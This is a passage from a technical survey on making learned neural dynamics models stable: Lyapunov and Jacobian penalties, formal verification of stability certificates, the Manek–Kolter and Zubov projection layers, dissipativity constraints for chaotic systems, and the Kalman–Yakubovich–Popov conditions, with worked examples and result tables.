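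However, many stable systems violate this condition. For the mass, spring and damper with m = k = b = 1, the rows of A are (0, 1) and (−1, −1), so the penalty is 1 + 2ε. No change of coordinates makes the penalty zero, because the diagonal entries of A always sum to −1 and its determinant is always 1. A zero penalty would require the product of the off-diagonal entries to be smaller than 1/4 in absolute value, but a determinant of 1 requires it to be at least 3/4. Training with this penalty therefore pulls the model away from the true plant.

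Sivaranjani and colleagues also use a damped pendulum to compare a sampled Lyapunov penalty with a hard constraint, with 10,000 pairs of states and their rates of change as data. The hard constraint, explained in the next section, corrects f̂ so that V always decreases. After 2,000 training steps, both models produced stable trajectories, and the one with the hard constraint was more accurate. This is weak evidence against penalties, because the printed penalty, V(f̂(x)) − V(x), would measure the change in V if f̂ gave the next state, but here f̂ gives the rate of change.

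The choice of region also matters. A damped pendulum has a second equilibrium in the upright position, where dV/dt is zero for every V, so a penalty that covers this state cannot reach zero for an accurate model. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, discuss the choice of region for image classifiers and argue that methods that fix it in advance lose accuracy because they constrain the model too much or too little.

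Their solution is to learn the region with the help of Zubov's theorem. Let W = 1 − e^(−V), which is 0 at the equilibrium and approaches 1 as V grows without limit. Under some technical conditions, the set where W < 1 is exactly the region of attraction if

dW/dt = −Φ(x)(1 − W)

for some function Φ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Since dW/dt = (1 − W) dV/dt, this amounts to dV/dt = −Φ(x), with V becoming infinite at the edge of the region. Luo and colleagues penalise the mismatch between the two sides of Zubov's equation. The penalty thus adapts the region to the model, but it still uses a finite number of points.

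### Penalties on the model's derivatives

Lyapunov penalties require an equilibrium or other set to which trajectories should converge. Forcing a model of a chaotic plant to be contracting would be wrong, because nearby trajectories of the plant separate. For chaotic plants, researchers use less specific methods, such as limiting the model's Jacobian, training on noisy or interpolated states, and training on long simulated sequences. Janvier and Meunier show that all these methods act on terms in the two-step error given earlier.

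Jacobian regularisation adds the sum of the squared entries of the model's Jacobian Ĵ to the loss. For large systems, it takes less computation to estimate this sum as the average of |Ĵv|² over random directions v. Janvier and Meunier use ten directions. Adding noise e to the input while keeping the target fixed has a similar effect, because f̂(x + e) − f̂(x) is approximately Ĵe and the loss therefore falls as Ĵ shrinks.

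A small Jacobian, like a small Lipschitz constant, is not evidence of stability. Adding noise to the states during training is more informative if a simulator recomputes the target at each shifted state, because the model then learns the plant's Jacobian instead of a small one. Kang and colleagues do this in their Lorenz experiments.

Interpolation methods fit a smooth curve through the recorded states and train at intermediate points, with the slope of the curve as the target. In the earlier notation, the model's error a short time γ further along the trajectory is approximately E + γ J_E f, so training there also corrects J_E f, the derivative of the error in the direction of motion. Janvier and Meunier estimate the same derivative term from recordings by comparing

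(f̂(x(t + Δt)) − f̂(x(t))) / Δt with (x(t + 2Δt) − 2x(t + Δt) + x(t)) / Δt²

Dividing by Δt² amplifies measurement noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.005, the error in the second expression has a standard deviation of about 1.2 for Δt = 0.1 and about 120 for Δt = 0.01.

The results depend on the system. Penalising the size of the Jacobian, which did worst on the rigid body, stabilised models of the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The finite-difference comparison did best on that equation, better than a version that used the true derivatives. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a loss that matches the plant's acceleration had the lowest mean squared error of four methods, 0.000083, but the test trajectories lasted only ten seconds, the same as in training.

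On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, two-step training with any of these penalties required less computation per epoch than ten-step training without them. The penalty weight λ is hard to choose. Janvier and Meunier tried values from 10⁻² or 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹³ and picked the one with the lowest error on short sequences, although they note that divergence can appear very late in a simulation. They trained each method with only one random seed on the rigid body and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, so the ranking of the methods may partly reflect chance.

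Penalties like these are often the practical choice for chaotic plants. Sivaranjani and colleagues also recommend soft constraints for models that learn while the machine is running, where speed may matter more than avoiding an occasional small violation.

### How many samples a proof would need

A penalty of zero at every sampled state does not prove that the condition holds between samples. Suppose g = dV/dt + αV is at most −0.1 at every sample and has Lipschitz constant 10. Then g can rise by at most 0.1 over a distance of 0.01, so the samples prove the condition only if every state lies within 0.01 of a sample.

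On a grid with spacing s in n dimensions, the centre of each cell is s√n/2 away from the nearest grid points. Setting this distance to 0.01 gives 100√n points along each side of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, or (100√n)ⁿ in total.

| State dimension | Grid points | Time at a billion evaluations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 20 microseconds |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 1.6 seconds |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 60 hours |
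| 10 | 10²⁵ | 300 million years |

A better arrangement of points would not help much, because covering the six-dimensional cube with balls of radius 0.01 takes at least 1.2 × 10¹³ balls.

If a million fresh random states all satisfy the condition, one can be 95% confident that violations occupy less than about three millionths of the region. Violations in such a small volume can still affect many trajectories, because trajectories do not visit all states equally often. In six dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium fills less than a ten-millionth of the cube, yet every trajectory that converges to the equilibrium must enter that ball.

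The margin of 0.1 also cannot be achieved near the equilibrium, where g is zero. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) therefore splits the proof into an analysis near the origin and a check of the neighbourhoods of the sampled training points.

Larger cells are possible where g varies slowly. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a bound H on the second derivatives. In a ball of radius r around a point c, Taylor's theorem gives

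g(x) ≤ g(c) + |∇g(c)| r + ½Hr²

If the gradient at c has length 1 and H = 10, a margin of 0.1 covers a radius of 0.073 instead of 0.01. In six dimensions, the larger ball has about 150,000 times the volume of the smaller one. The radius is no larger where the gradient actually has length 10.

### Proving the condition after training

Once training ends, f̂ and V are fixed functions, so the condition that g(x) < 0 for every x in a given box is either true or false. A verifier can prove it, find a counterexample or run out of time.

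One approach uses a satisfiability solver, which searches for a state with g(x) ≥ 0 and eliminates parts of the box until it finds such a state or has eliminated the whole box. Solvers for nonlinear functions, such as dReal, work to a numerical tolerance, so they cannot determine whether g(x) < 0 arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, where g approaches zero.

Another approach, sum-of-squares programming, applies when f̂ and V are polynomials. It tries to write −g as a sum of squares of other polynomials, which can never be negative, and finds the coefficients by convex optimisation. The restriction to polynomials can rule out a proof. An example is the system

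dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂

All its trajectories converge to the origin, as V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² shows, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved that no polynomial V works on the whole plane. On a bounded region a polynomial is enough. For V = x₁² + kx₂²,

dV/dt = 2x₁²(x₂ − 1) − 2kx₂²

which is negative away from the origin as long as |x₁| < 2√k.

Branch-and-bound methods calculate guaranteed bounds on g and split the box wherever the bounds are inconclusive. For example, if dx/dt = −x + x²/2 and V = x²/2, then V decreases wherever x² − x³/2 is positive. For x between 0.5 and 1, x² is at least 0.25 and x³/2 is at most 0.5, so the difference is at least −0.25, which is too low to prove that V decreases. Splitting the interval at 0.75 raises the lower bounds to 0.039 and 0.0625 on the two halves, which proves that V decreases on the whole interval.

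Bounding each term separately ignores that both depend on the same x. The verifier α,β-CROWN, described in the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), instead encloses each operation between two linear functions and combines them into a single linear bound on the whole expression. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Li and colleagues contrast this with satisfiability, mixed-integer and sum-of-squares methods, which make little use of graphics processors and typically scale poorly.

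The discrete-time example also shows why tolerances matter. The program checks that V(next state) ≤ 0.9 V(x) + 10⁻⁶. For trajectories that stay in the box, this proves that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that the state converges to the equilibrium.

A third approach makes V a network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z). Such a network divides the state space into polyhedra and is linear, up to a constant, on each of them. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the polyhedra and checks them in parallel. V takes its minimum on each polyhedron at a corner, so positivity needs to be checked only at the corners. V's gradient is constant on each polyhedron, so checking the decrease condition requires bounds only on the vector field. Near the origin, dV/dt then shrinks in proportion to |x| instead of |x|², which makes its sign easier to determine. The check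 leaves out only states whose coordinates are all below 10⁻⁶ in magnitude, whereas the solver-based tools tested in the paper leave out states within a radius of about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² of the origin.

Checking either positivity or the decrease condition for a ReLU candidate is co-NP-complete. A single state can refute a false candidate, but no algorithm can confirm every valid one in polynomial time unless P = NP.

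### Retraining on counterexamples

A counterexample shows where the candidate fails, so it is a useful training point. Yarbrough and colleagues first train V on evenly spread samples, with a penalty on violations of the Lyapunov conditions. The verifier then returns counterexamples from across the region, and a local search moves those that violate the decrease condition to the worst violation nearby. The program adds the resulting points and fresh samples to the training set, then repeats the training and verification until the verifier finds no violation. In one round for an inverted pendulum, the verifier returned fifteen counterexamples.

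Yarbrough and colleagues replace max(0, z) in their loss with log(1 + e^(8z))/8, which equals 0.087 at z = 0. The loss is therefore still positive for states that barely satisfy the condition, so training pushes the network to satisfy it with a margin. They train only V, because their vector fields are given. With a learned model, the same loop can also adjust f̂, as long as the trajectory loss remains part of the objective.

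The loop may never finish, and small violations can survive many rounds. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) excludes the remaining violations by giving up part of the region. During branch and bound, the program searches the most doubtful boxes for counterexamples and shrinks the range of V values to be certified until the range excludes them. This requires only one verification run, whereas earlier methods repeated the whole verification for each trial boundary.

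### What current verifiers can handle

Yarbrough and colleagues compared their program with FOSSIL and LyZNet, which both use dReal, and with a two-stage method based on bound propagation. The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of one hour per run. A dash means they did not report a run.

| System | States | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Bound propagation | Yarbrough and colleagues | Their network V |
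|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial example, x₁ from −10 to 10 | 2 | 12 | 225 | 410 | 8 | 2 layers of 8 |
| Polynomial example, x₁ from −100 to 100 | 2 | timeout | 175 | timeout | 19 | 2 layers of 16 |
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 | 2 layers of 8 |
| Lorenz system, non-chaotic setting | 3 | timeout | 251 | 425 | 43 | 2 layers of 24 |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | timeout | timeout | error | 3,194 | 3 layers of 14 |
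| Epidemic on a network | 5 | 112 | – | – | 10 | 3 layers of 8 |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | timeout | – | – | 77 | 3 layers of 8 |

The difficulty depends on the equations and the controller as well as the number of states. The ten-state epidemic model, which has simple quadratic equations, took 77 seconds, while the four-state robot arm took 53 minutes. The verifier must bound the arm's trigonometric terms, its inverse mass matrix and a controller with four layers of 64 units.

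The networks differ in size, so the times are not a direct comparison of the verifiers. The bound-propagation method used two layers of 40 or 64 units. A certificate may also exist even when a run times out. For the polynomial example on the larger box, V = x₁² + 2,501x₂² is a valid certificate, and FOSSIL's networks, which square their inputs, can represent it.

LyZNet and the bound-propagation method certify a region of attraction, while the other two tools check the Lyapunov conditions on a whole box. Yarbrough and colleagues treat the box as the certified region, but trajectories can leave it. In the polynomial example, the trajectory from (10, 10) leaves the smaller box immediately, and x₁ rises to about 8,100 before falling back towards zero. The trajectory converges, but a check inside the box cannot prove this. For V = x₁² + 26x₂², the largest level set inside the box reaches only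 to |x₂| = 1.96.

In all these tests the plant's equations are known, and neural networks appear only in V and in some controllers. In a neural ODE the vector field is itself a network, often a much larger one. For example, Janvier and Meunier's model of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has 256 states and hidden layers of 200 ReLU units. The theorem of Yarbrough and colleagues would not cover this model even if it were smaller, because the theorem requires a continuously differentiable vector field and ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

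## Projecting the vector field so that an energy function decreases

*Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) builds stability into the model, so it does not need to be verified after training. The model's final layer corrects the velocity at every state where the energy function V would not decrease fast enough. The model is therefore stable with any weights, whether random or trained.

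### The Manek–Kolter layer

The model contains two networks, which train together. One computes a provisional velocity f₀(x), and the other computes a candidate Lyapunov function V(x). The final velocity is

f = f₀ − ∇V max(0, ∇V'f₀ + αV) / |∇V|²

where α > 0 sets the required rate of decay. If f₀ already satisfies ∇V'f₀ ≤ −αV, the maximum is zero and f equals f₀. Otherwise the layer changes the component of f₀ along ∇V just enough to give dV/dt = −αV. Among all velocities that satisfy the condition, this one is the closest to f₀.

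For example, let V = |x|²/2 and α = 1, and suppose f₀ = (0.5, 1) at the state x = (1, 0). There V = 0.5 and ∇V = (1, 0), so ∇V'f₀ + αV = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The layer subtracts (1, 0), which gives f = (−0.5, 1) and dV/dt = −0.5 = −αV. The state now moves toward the origin instead of away from it, and its motion around the origin is unchanged.

The layer works only if ∇V is nonzero everywhere except at the equilibrium. At any other state with ∇V = 0, dV/dt would be zero for every velocity, and the formula would divide by zero. Manek and Kolter therefore build V from an input-convex network, whose output g(x) is a convex function of x. Each layer of this network combines the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights, adds a linear function of x with unrestricted weights, and applies a convex, non-decreasing activation. They then set

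V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε|x|²

where ε is a small positive constant and σ is a smoothed ReLU: zero for negative inputs, quadratic just above zero and linear after that. This V is strictly convex, has its only minimum at the origin and lies between two multiples of |x|². Together with dV/dt ≤ −αV, that makes the origin exponentially stable from every starting state, with rate α/2.

Convexity also limits the model, because every set {V ≤ c} has to be convex. Manek and Kolter suggest relaxing this requirement by replacing g(x) with g(φ(x)), where φ is a smooth invertible function. However, their formula doesn't apply φ to the term ε|x|², so the gradients of the two terms can cancel at a state other than the origin, which breaks the guarantee. Using ε|φ(x) − φ(0)|² instead avoids the problem if φ also has an invertible Jacobian.

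In a test on a damped pendulum with eight links, a plain network's error kept growing over about 1,000 time steps, while the stable model's error eventually fell. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the pendulum and the stable model both come to rest at the same point. Manek and Kolter also used the layer to generate video from a 320-dimensional compressed representation of the frames. A plain network's trajectory soon diverged and produced a static image, but the stable model kept producing realistic frames.

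*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) adapts the idea to models that predict the next state instead of the velocity. If V is too large at the predicted state z, the model moves the prediction towards the origin. When V is convex, an explicit formula gives how far to move it, because V(γz) ≤ γV(z) for any γ between 0 and 1. A non-convex V requires a numerical root search at each step.

### Loss of Lipschitz continuity at the equilibrium

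At the origin, the Manek–Kolter formula divides zero by zero. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) says the definition "becomes vague" there. In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) identify a more serious problem. The factor ∇V/|∇V|² grows without bound near the equilibrium, so the corrected vector field may not be Lipschitz there, and the differential equation may not be well-posed.

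Suppose that V = |x|²/2, α = 1 and f₀ = (1, 0) at every state. At (−0.01, 0), f₀ points inwards and V already falls fast enough, so the layer leaves it unchanged and f = (1, 0). At (0.01, 0), f₀ points outwards, and the layer replaces it with f = (−0.005, 0). The velocity jumps by about 1 across the origin, however close the two states are. Setting f(0) = 0 by hand makes the origin an equilibrium but does not remove the jump.

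The jump arises because f₀ is not zero at the origin, as is normal for a plain network. Subtracting the constant f₀(0) from the network's output removes the jump for the V described above. Both the shifted output and the correction then shrink in proportion to |x|, and the corrected field is Lipschitz near the origin. Harting and colleagues make the same subtraction in their model.

### Systems that are stable only locally

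A more fundamental limitation is that every trajectory of a Manek–Kolter model converges to the origin, while many real systems have a bounded region of attraction. In the system dx/dt = −x + x³, states between −1 and 1 converge to zero and states with |x| > 1 diverge. At x = 1.5 the true velocity is +1.875. A globally stable model must have a negative velocity at every positive x, so its error at x = 1.5 exceeds 1.875 however large its networks are.

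The model is also wrong on the boundary of the region. If this boundary is a closed orbit, V returns to its starting value after each circuit of the true trajectory, so it cannot decrease all the way round. At some point on the orbit, the true velocity F satisfies ∇V'F ≥ 0, so the model's velocity must differ from F there by at least αV/|∇V|. This error is small only where V is very steep. The same bound applies at the upright equilibrium of a damped pendulum.

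### The Zubov projection layer

Harting and colleagues solve this problem by prescribing how V changes both inside and outside the region of attraction. Let n = ∇V/|∇V| be the direction in which V rises fastest, with n = 0 at the origin. Their layer removes the whole component of f₀ along n and replaces it with a learned one:

f = f₀ − n(n'f₀) − n ω(1 − V²)

Here ω is a third network, which is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. Since f₀ no longer contributes any motion along ∇V,

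dV/dt = −|∇V| ω (1 − V²)

Where V is below 1, it falls and the state converges to the origin. Where V equals 1, it stays constant, and where V is above 1, it rises. The model's region of attraction is therefore exactly the set V < 1. This boundary follows from the formula, whereas a Lyapunov function found after training usually certifies only part of the region.

With V = |x|²/2 and ω = |x|, the provisional velocity (0.5, 1) at x = (1, 0) becomes (−0.75, 1), so the state moves toward the origin. At x = (2, 0), V is 2 and 1 − V² is −3, so the same provisional velocity becomes (6, 1) and the state moves away from the origin. The boundary between the two cases is the circle of radius √2, where 1 − V² changes sign.

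The equation for dV/dt is a version of Zubov's equation, which Luo and colleagues impose through a penalty. It can describe a real system exactly if V and ω are chosen well. Let U(x) be the integral of |x(t)|² over the whole future trajectory from x. This integral is finite inside the region of attraction and grows without limit towards its boundary. Along a trajectory dU/dt = −|x|², so V = tanh(U) satisfies

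dV/dt = −|x|²(1 − V²)

and approaches 1 at the boundary. The matching ω is |x|²/|∇V|.

For dx/dt = −x + x³, the integral is U = −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives V = x²/(2 − x²) and ω = |x|(2 − x²)²/4. V equals 1 exactly at x = ±1. With these functions, the layer returns −x + x³ for any f₀, because in one dimension it replaces the whole velocity.

### What the model can approximate

Harting and colleagues prove a universal approximation theorem for this layer. They assume that the plant's vector field F is continuously differentiable, and three times continuously differentiable near the origin. They also assume that F(0) = 0 and that every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of F at the origin has negative real part, which makes the origin exponentially stable. The theorem applies to any closed, bounded set that lies inside the region of attraction and has the origin in its interior. If the three network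 families can approximate every admissible f₀, V and ω on this set to any accuracy, including the gradient of V, then for every ε > 0 some choice of weights gives |F − f| ≤ ε throughout the set.

The proof compares the learned V and ω with the ideal functions V* = tanh(U) and ω* = |x|²/|∇V*|. Writing ψ = −ω(1 − V²) for the prescribed component, and ψ* for its ideal version, the error satisfies

|F − f| ≤ 2|F − f₀| + 2(|F|/|∇V*|) |∇V* − ∇V| + |ψ* − ψ|

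Under the assumptions, |F| and |∇V*| vanish at the same rate at the origin, so the ratio |F|/|∇V*| stays bounded and accurate networks give an accurate model.

The assumptions exclude the earlier example dx/dt = −x³, whose slope at the origin is zero. The theorem also does not apply on or beyond the boundary of the region of attraction. For the networks that Harting and colleagues use, the theorem remains conditional because they can show the required approximation property for f₀ but not for V or ω.

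Their V is |g(x) − g(0)|²/2, where g is a bi-Lipschitz network, meaning that it stretches or compresses distances only by bounded factors. This V allows non-convex regions of attraction, and its only critical point is the origin. They choose ω = σ(N(x) − N(0)) + c|x|, where N is a network, σ is again the smoothed ReLU and c is a small positive constant. The vector field is then Lipschitz near every state, and the origin is exponentially stable.

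### Learning the boundary from trajectories

The formula makes the set where V < 1 the model's region of attraction, but training has to match this region to the plant's. Harting and colleagues use the fact that a real trajectory can neither enter nor leave the true region. If a recorded trajectory starts where V ≥ 1 and later reaches V < 1, the estimated region is too small, and an extra term in the loss lowers V at the starting state. If a trajectory starts where V < 1 and later leaves that set, another term raises V at the starting state. The trajectory loss counts only trajectories that start inside the current estimate.

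They tested the method on three systems with two states each. Two are versions of the Van der Pol oscillator with time reversed,

dx₁/dt = −x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − μ(1 − x₁²)x₂

with μ = 1 and μ = 3. Reversing time makes the origin stable and turns the oscillator's limit cycle into the boundary of the region of attraction. The remaining system describes two connected electrical machines:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −0.5x₂ − sin(x₁ + π/3) + sin(π/3)

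The comparison is with a sum-of-squares method that searches for a Lyapunov polynomial of degree 6. The percentages below are calculated from the precision and F1 scores in the paper.

| System | True region found, Zubov layer | True region found, sum of squares | Wrongly included share of estimate, Zubov layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 97% | 82% | 0% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 94% | 51% | 0.7% |
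| Two-machine power system | 94% | 11% | 3.3% |

The Zubov layer finds much more of the region than the sum-of-squares method, even though the sum-of-squares method is given the equations. The layer's region is exact for the model but only an estimate for the plant. The last column shows the false positives, which are states that converge in the model but diverge in the plant. In the power system, they make up about one in thirty of the states inside the estimated region. The sum-of-squares estimates contained none. Harting and colleagues attribute the false positives to the finite number of training trajectories, since a state that diverges is easy to miss if no recorded run started near it.

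Harting and colleagues also compared trajectories inside the estimated region with those of a Manek–Kolter model and a port-Hamiltonian model, an energy-based design described in the next section. The table gives the mean relative error.

| System | Zubov layer | Manek–Kolter | Port-Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.018 | 0.603 | 2.920 |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.524 | 0.571 | 22.243 |
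| Two-machine power system | 0.162 | 0.075 | 0.083 |

At μ = 3, the Zubov layer and the Manek–Kolter model have similar mean errors, but their median errors are 0.078 and 0.653 respectively. The Zubov layer follows most trajectories well and a few very badly. Harting and colleagues suspect that the networks for V and ω are not flexible enough, which would be consistent with the gap in the theorem.

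On the power system, the Zubov layer has the highest mean error of the three models, and its median error of 0.014 is seven times that of the Manek–Kolter model. According to Harting and colleagues, a small change to this vector field makes it globally stable, so the other two models lose little accuracy by assuming global stability and do not have to learn a boundary. An engineer who needs only trajectories near the equilibrium may therefore do better with the simpler layer, even if the plant is not globally stable. All three tests have only two states, so they do not show how many trajectories the method would need to locate a boundary in higher dimensions.

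### Limit cycles and other invariant sets

A heart or an electronic oscillator settles into a repeating motion instead of coming to rest. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) extended the Manek–Kolter layer to such systems by letting V measure how far the state is from an invariant set, which is a set that trajectories never leave, such as a limit cycle or a line of equilibria.

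The shape of the set is usually unknown, so they start with a simple shape, such as a circle, in new coordinates z = φ(x). An invertible network φ learns to bend the circle into the shape that the data require. In these coordinates,

V(z) = σ(q(z) − q(Pz)) + ε|z − Pz|²

where q is an input-convex network and Pz is the point of the set closest to z. Away from the set, a correction like Manek and Kolter's makes V decrease. On the set, another correction removes the component of velocity that would carry the state off it.

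The printed formula for returning to the original coordinates is wrong for a differential equation. It applies φ⁻¹ to the velocity dz/dt, but the velocity should be multiplied by the inverse of the Jacobian of φ. The guarantee carries over to x only with this correction. For example, if φ(x) = x + 1 and dz/dt = −z, the equilibrium should be at x = −1, but the printed formula gives dx/dt = −x − 2, whose equilibrium is at x = −2.

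The construction of V also assumes that the simple shape is convex, but a circle is not convex, and its centre has no unique closest point on the circle. A limit cycle in the plane also always encloses at least one equilibrium. A trajectory that starts at this equilibrium stays there, so convergence to the cycle from every state is impossible in both the model and the plant.

In their most demanding experiment, Takeishi and Kawahara modelled the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices grow until they form a steady repeating pattern. They compressed 89,351 flow values into 26 coordinates and trained only on the growth phase. When started near the repeating pattern, their model continued to oscillate plausibly, with a slightly shifted phase. A plain model and a model with a stable equilibrium both failed to reproduce the oscillation. The equilibrium model was bound to fail because its guarantee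 forces it to come to rest. The modeller has to know in advance that a cycle exists, and imposing the wrong kind of set would cause a similar failure.

### Several stable equilibria

Some systems have several stable equilibria and settle at one or another depending on their history. Griss Salas and King (2026) argue in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* that models with a jointly learned Lyapunov function V can represent only one region of attraction. This is true of the Manek–Kolter layer, but Harting and colleagues cite three designs in which V has several minima, each a possible stable equilibrium. These designs do not give an explicit region of attraction for each equilibrium.

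Griss Salas and King do without a Lyapunov function. They write the model as

dx/dt = −r(x)(x − g(x, u))

with the multiplication entry by entry. The network r has only positive outputs, and the outputs of g stay inside a fixed box. Each coordinate of the state moves towards the corresponding coordinate of g, so a trajectory that starts in the box cannot leave it. Equilibria are the states where x = g(x, u), and there can be any number of them.

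The test system was dx/dt = u + x − x³, which has two stable equilibria when the input u lies between about −0.385 and 0.385. The training runs lasted only 0.25 time units, but the model reproduced both branches of equilibria and stayed accurate in simulations of 100 time units. The short duration was less of a limitation because the runs started from 51 states for each of 51 input values and so covered the whole range of x and u.

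Griss Salas and King describe their guarantee as trajectory stability, but in two or more dimensions it is only boundedness. Takeishi and Kawahara's test system with a circular limit cycle,

dx₁/dt = x₁ − x₂ − x₁|x|²,  dx₂/dt = x₁ + x₂ − x₂|x|²

fits the same form on the square from −2 to 2, with r = 15 and g equal to x plus one fifteenth of the velocity. This system oscillates forever. With a single state and a constant input, by contrast, a bounded trajectory must converge to an equilibrium, so in the example with two stable equilibria the stronger claim holds.

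### Keeping chaotic models bounded

For a chaotic plant, convergence to a point or a cycle would be wrong, but the model should still not run off to infinity. Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, therefore require

dV/dt ≤ c − V

with V = (x − x₀)'Q(x − x₀), where training determines the centre x₀, the positive definite matrix Q and the level c. Outside the ellipsoid V ≤ c, V must fall, and the excess V − c shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). Inside the ellipsoid V may rise and fall, which leaves room for chaos, but it cannot pass c. They call this property dissipativity, a usage common in the study of chaos that involves no inputs or supply rate.

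The layer is the Manek–Kolter formula with V − c in place of αV. This change also keeps the layer from dividing by a number close to zero near the centre of the ellipsoid, where ∇V vanishes. V − c equals −c at the centre, so the maximum is zero in a neighbourhood of it.

If an ellipsoid satisfies the condition, larger ones may satisfy it too, so Tang and colleagues add the ellipsoid's volume to the loss. The learned ellipsoid encloses the model's attractor and serves as an outer estimate of the plant's. Because the coefficient of V in the condition is fixed, the choice of time unit matters. A plant that returns to its attractor slowly would violate the condition far from the ellipsoid, and the layer would make the model return faster than the plant does.

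They compared the model with the same network without the layer by simulating 25 trajectories of 50,000 steps for each system. Every run with the layer stayed bounded. Without it, 24 of 25 runs became unbounded for a five-state Lorenz '96 system, and 6 of 25 for an eight-state approximation of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. On Lorenz '63, no run diverged even without the layer, and adding the layer raised the error in the energy spectrum by about a sixth.

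In the failures that Tang and colleagues describe as finite-time blow-up, the simulated values grew too large for the computer to represent. With common activations such as ReLU or tanh, a network's output grows at most in proportion to the state, so the exact solution can grow exponentially but cannot become infinite in finite time. The training sets for the two larger systems were also small, with four trajectories of 500 steps each, so a better-trained plain network might diverge less often, as the Lorenz '63 results of Kang and colleagues suggest.

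Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, applied the idea to neural operators, networks that here take a whole flow field and predict the field one time step later. Because ECO predicts the next state directly, its guarantee covers the computed states, whereas the 2024 guarantee is for the differential equation and leaves solver error to a separate analysis. The condition is

V(next state) ≤ α max(V(current state), c)

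with α slightly below 1. Trajectories outside the ellipsoid V ≤ c enter it after finitely many steps and then stay inside.

When a prediction ŵ violates the condition, ECO moves it onto the ellipsoid V = b, where b is the right side of the inequality. With w_c as the centre and Q = LL', the new point is

w̄ = w_c + √b (L')⁻¹(ŵ − w_c)/|ŵ − w_c|

This is generally not the closest point on the ellipsoid. For Q = diag(1, 4), b = 1 and a centre at zero, the formula sends (0.8, 0.3), which is already on the ellipsoid, to about (0.94, 0.18). Switching abruptly between ŵ and w̄ would therefore make the prediction jump at the boundary. ECO instead blends the two smoothly, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−k(b − V(ŵ)))) on ŵ.

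Blending allows a small violation, but Tang and colleagues show that the energy of the output is at most (1 + δ)²b, where δ = 1/(2kb + 2√(2kb)). A small enough α compensates for this excess. For k = 100 and c > 1/α, any α below 0.9913 is sufficient, and they use 0.99.

The table compares ECO with the same networks without the constraint. It gives the KL divergence between the model's long-run distribution and the true one, both for the field's values and for its two leading principal components. The divergence is zero when the distributions match. FNO and DeepONet are two types of neural operator, and a higher Reynolds number means a more turbulent flow.

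| System and network | Field values: plain | Field values: ECO | Components: plain | Components: ECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, FNO | 5.213 | 0.091 | 14.83 | 1.00 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, DeepONet | 3.355 | 0.030 | 13.40 | 1.76 |
| Navier–Stokes, Reynolds number 40, FNO | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Navier–Stokes, Reynolds number 40, DeepONet | 1.066 | 0.003 | 2.32 | 1.06 |
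| Navier–Stokes, Reynolds number 500, FNO | 1.530 | 0.004 | 14.25 | 0.33 |

The constraint helps most where the plain network diverges. For the FNO at Reynolds number 40, the plain network already matches the field values well. The constraint changes little in that case and makes the match slightly worse. A bounded model can still have noticeably wrong long-run statistics, as ECO does on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where its divergences for the leading components are 1.00 and 1.76. The constraint keeps the state inside the ellipsoid but does not determine how it moves there, so it would not rule out a false attractor like the one Kang and colleagues found if that attractor lay inside.

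## Building an energy balance with inputs and outputs into the model

The Manek–Kolter layer guarantees stability only when the model receives no input. For example, solutions of dx/dt = −x + xu decay to zero when u = 0 but grow exponentially when u is held at 2. To limit the effect of inputs, the model needs to be dissipative. Researchers have built in this property either by correcting the output of ordinary networks, as Manek and Kolter do for stability, or by assembling the vector field from parts that each have a role in an energy balance.

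### The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov conditions

Okamoto and Kojima consider models in which the input enters linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,  y = h(x)

With a storage function V and a quadratic supply rate w = y'Qy + 2y'Su + u'Ru, the unused supply w − dV/dt is a quadratic function of u at each state. Dissipativity requires that it never be negative, so one can write it as |ℓ(x) + W(x)u|² for some vector ℓ and matrix W. Matching the terms that are constant, linear and quadratic in u gives the nonlinear Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) conditions:

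∇V'f = h'Qh − |ℓ|²

½∇V'g = h'S − ℓ'W

W'W = R

The first condition requires the stored energy to change at the rate h'Qh minus a loss |ℓ|² when the input is zero, where h'Qh is the part of the supply that depends on the output alone. The second requires the power that enters through g to match the part of the supply that depends on the input and output together, apart from a term that involves ℓ. The third requires W to account for u'Ru, the part of the supply that depends on the input alone. When R = 0, W is also zero and the second condition reduces to ∇V'g = 2h'S.

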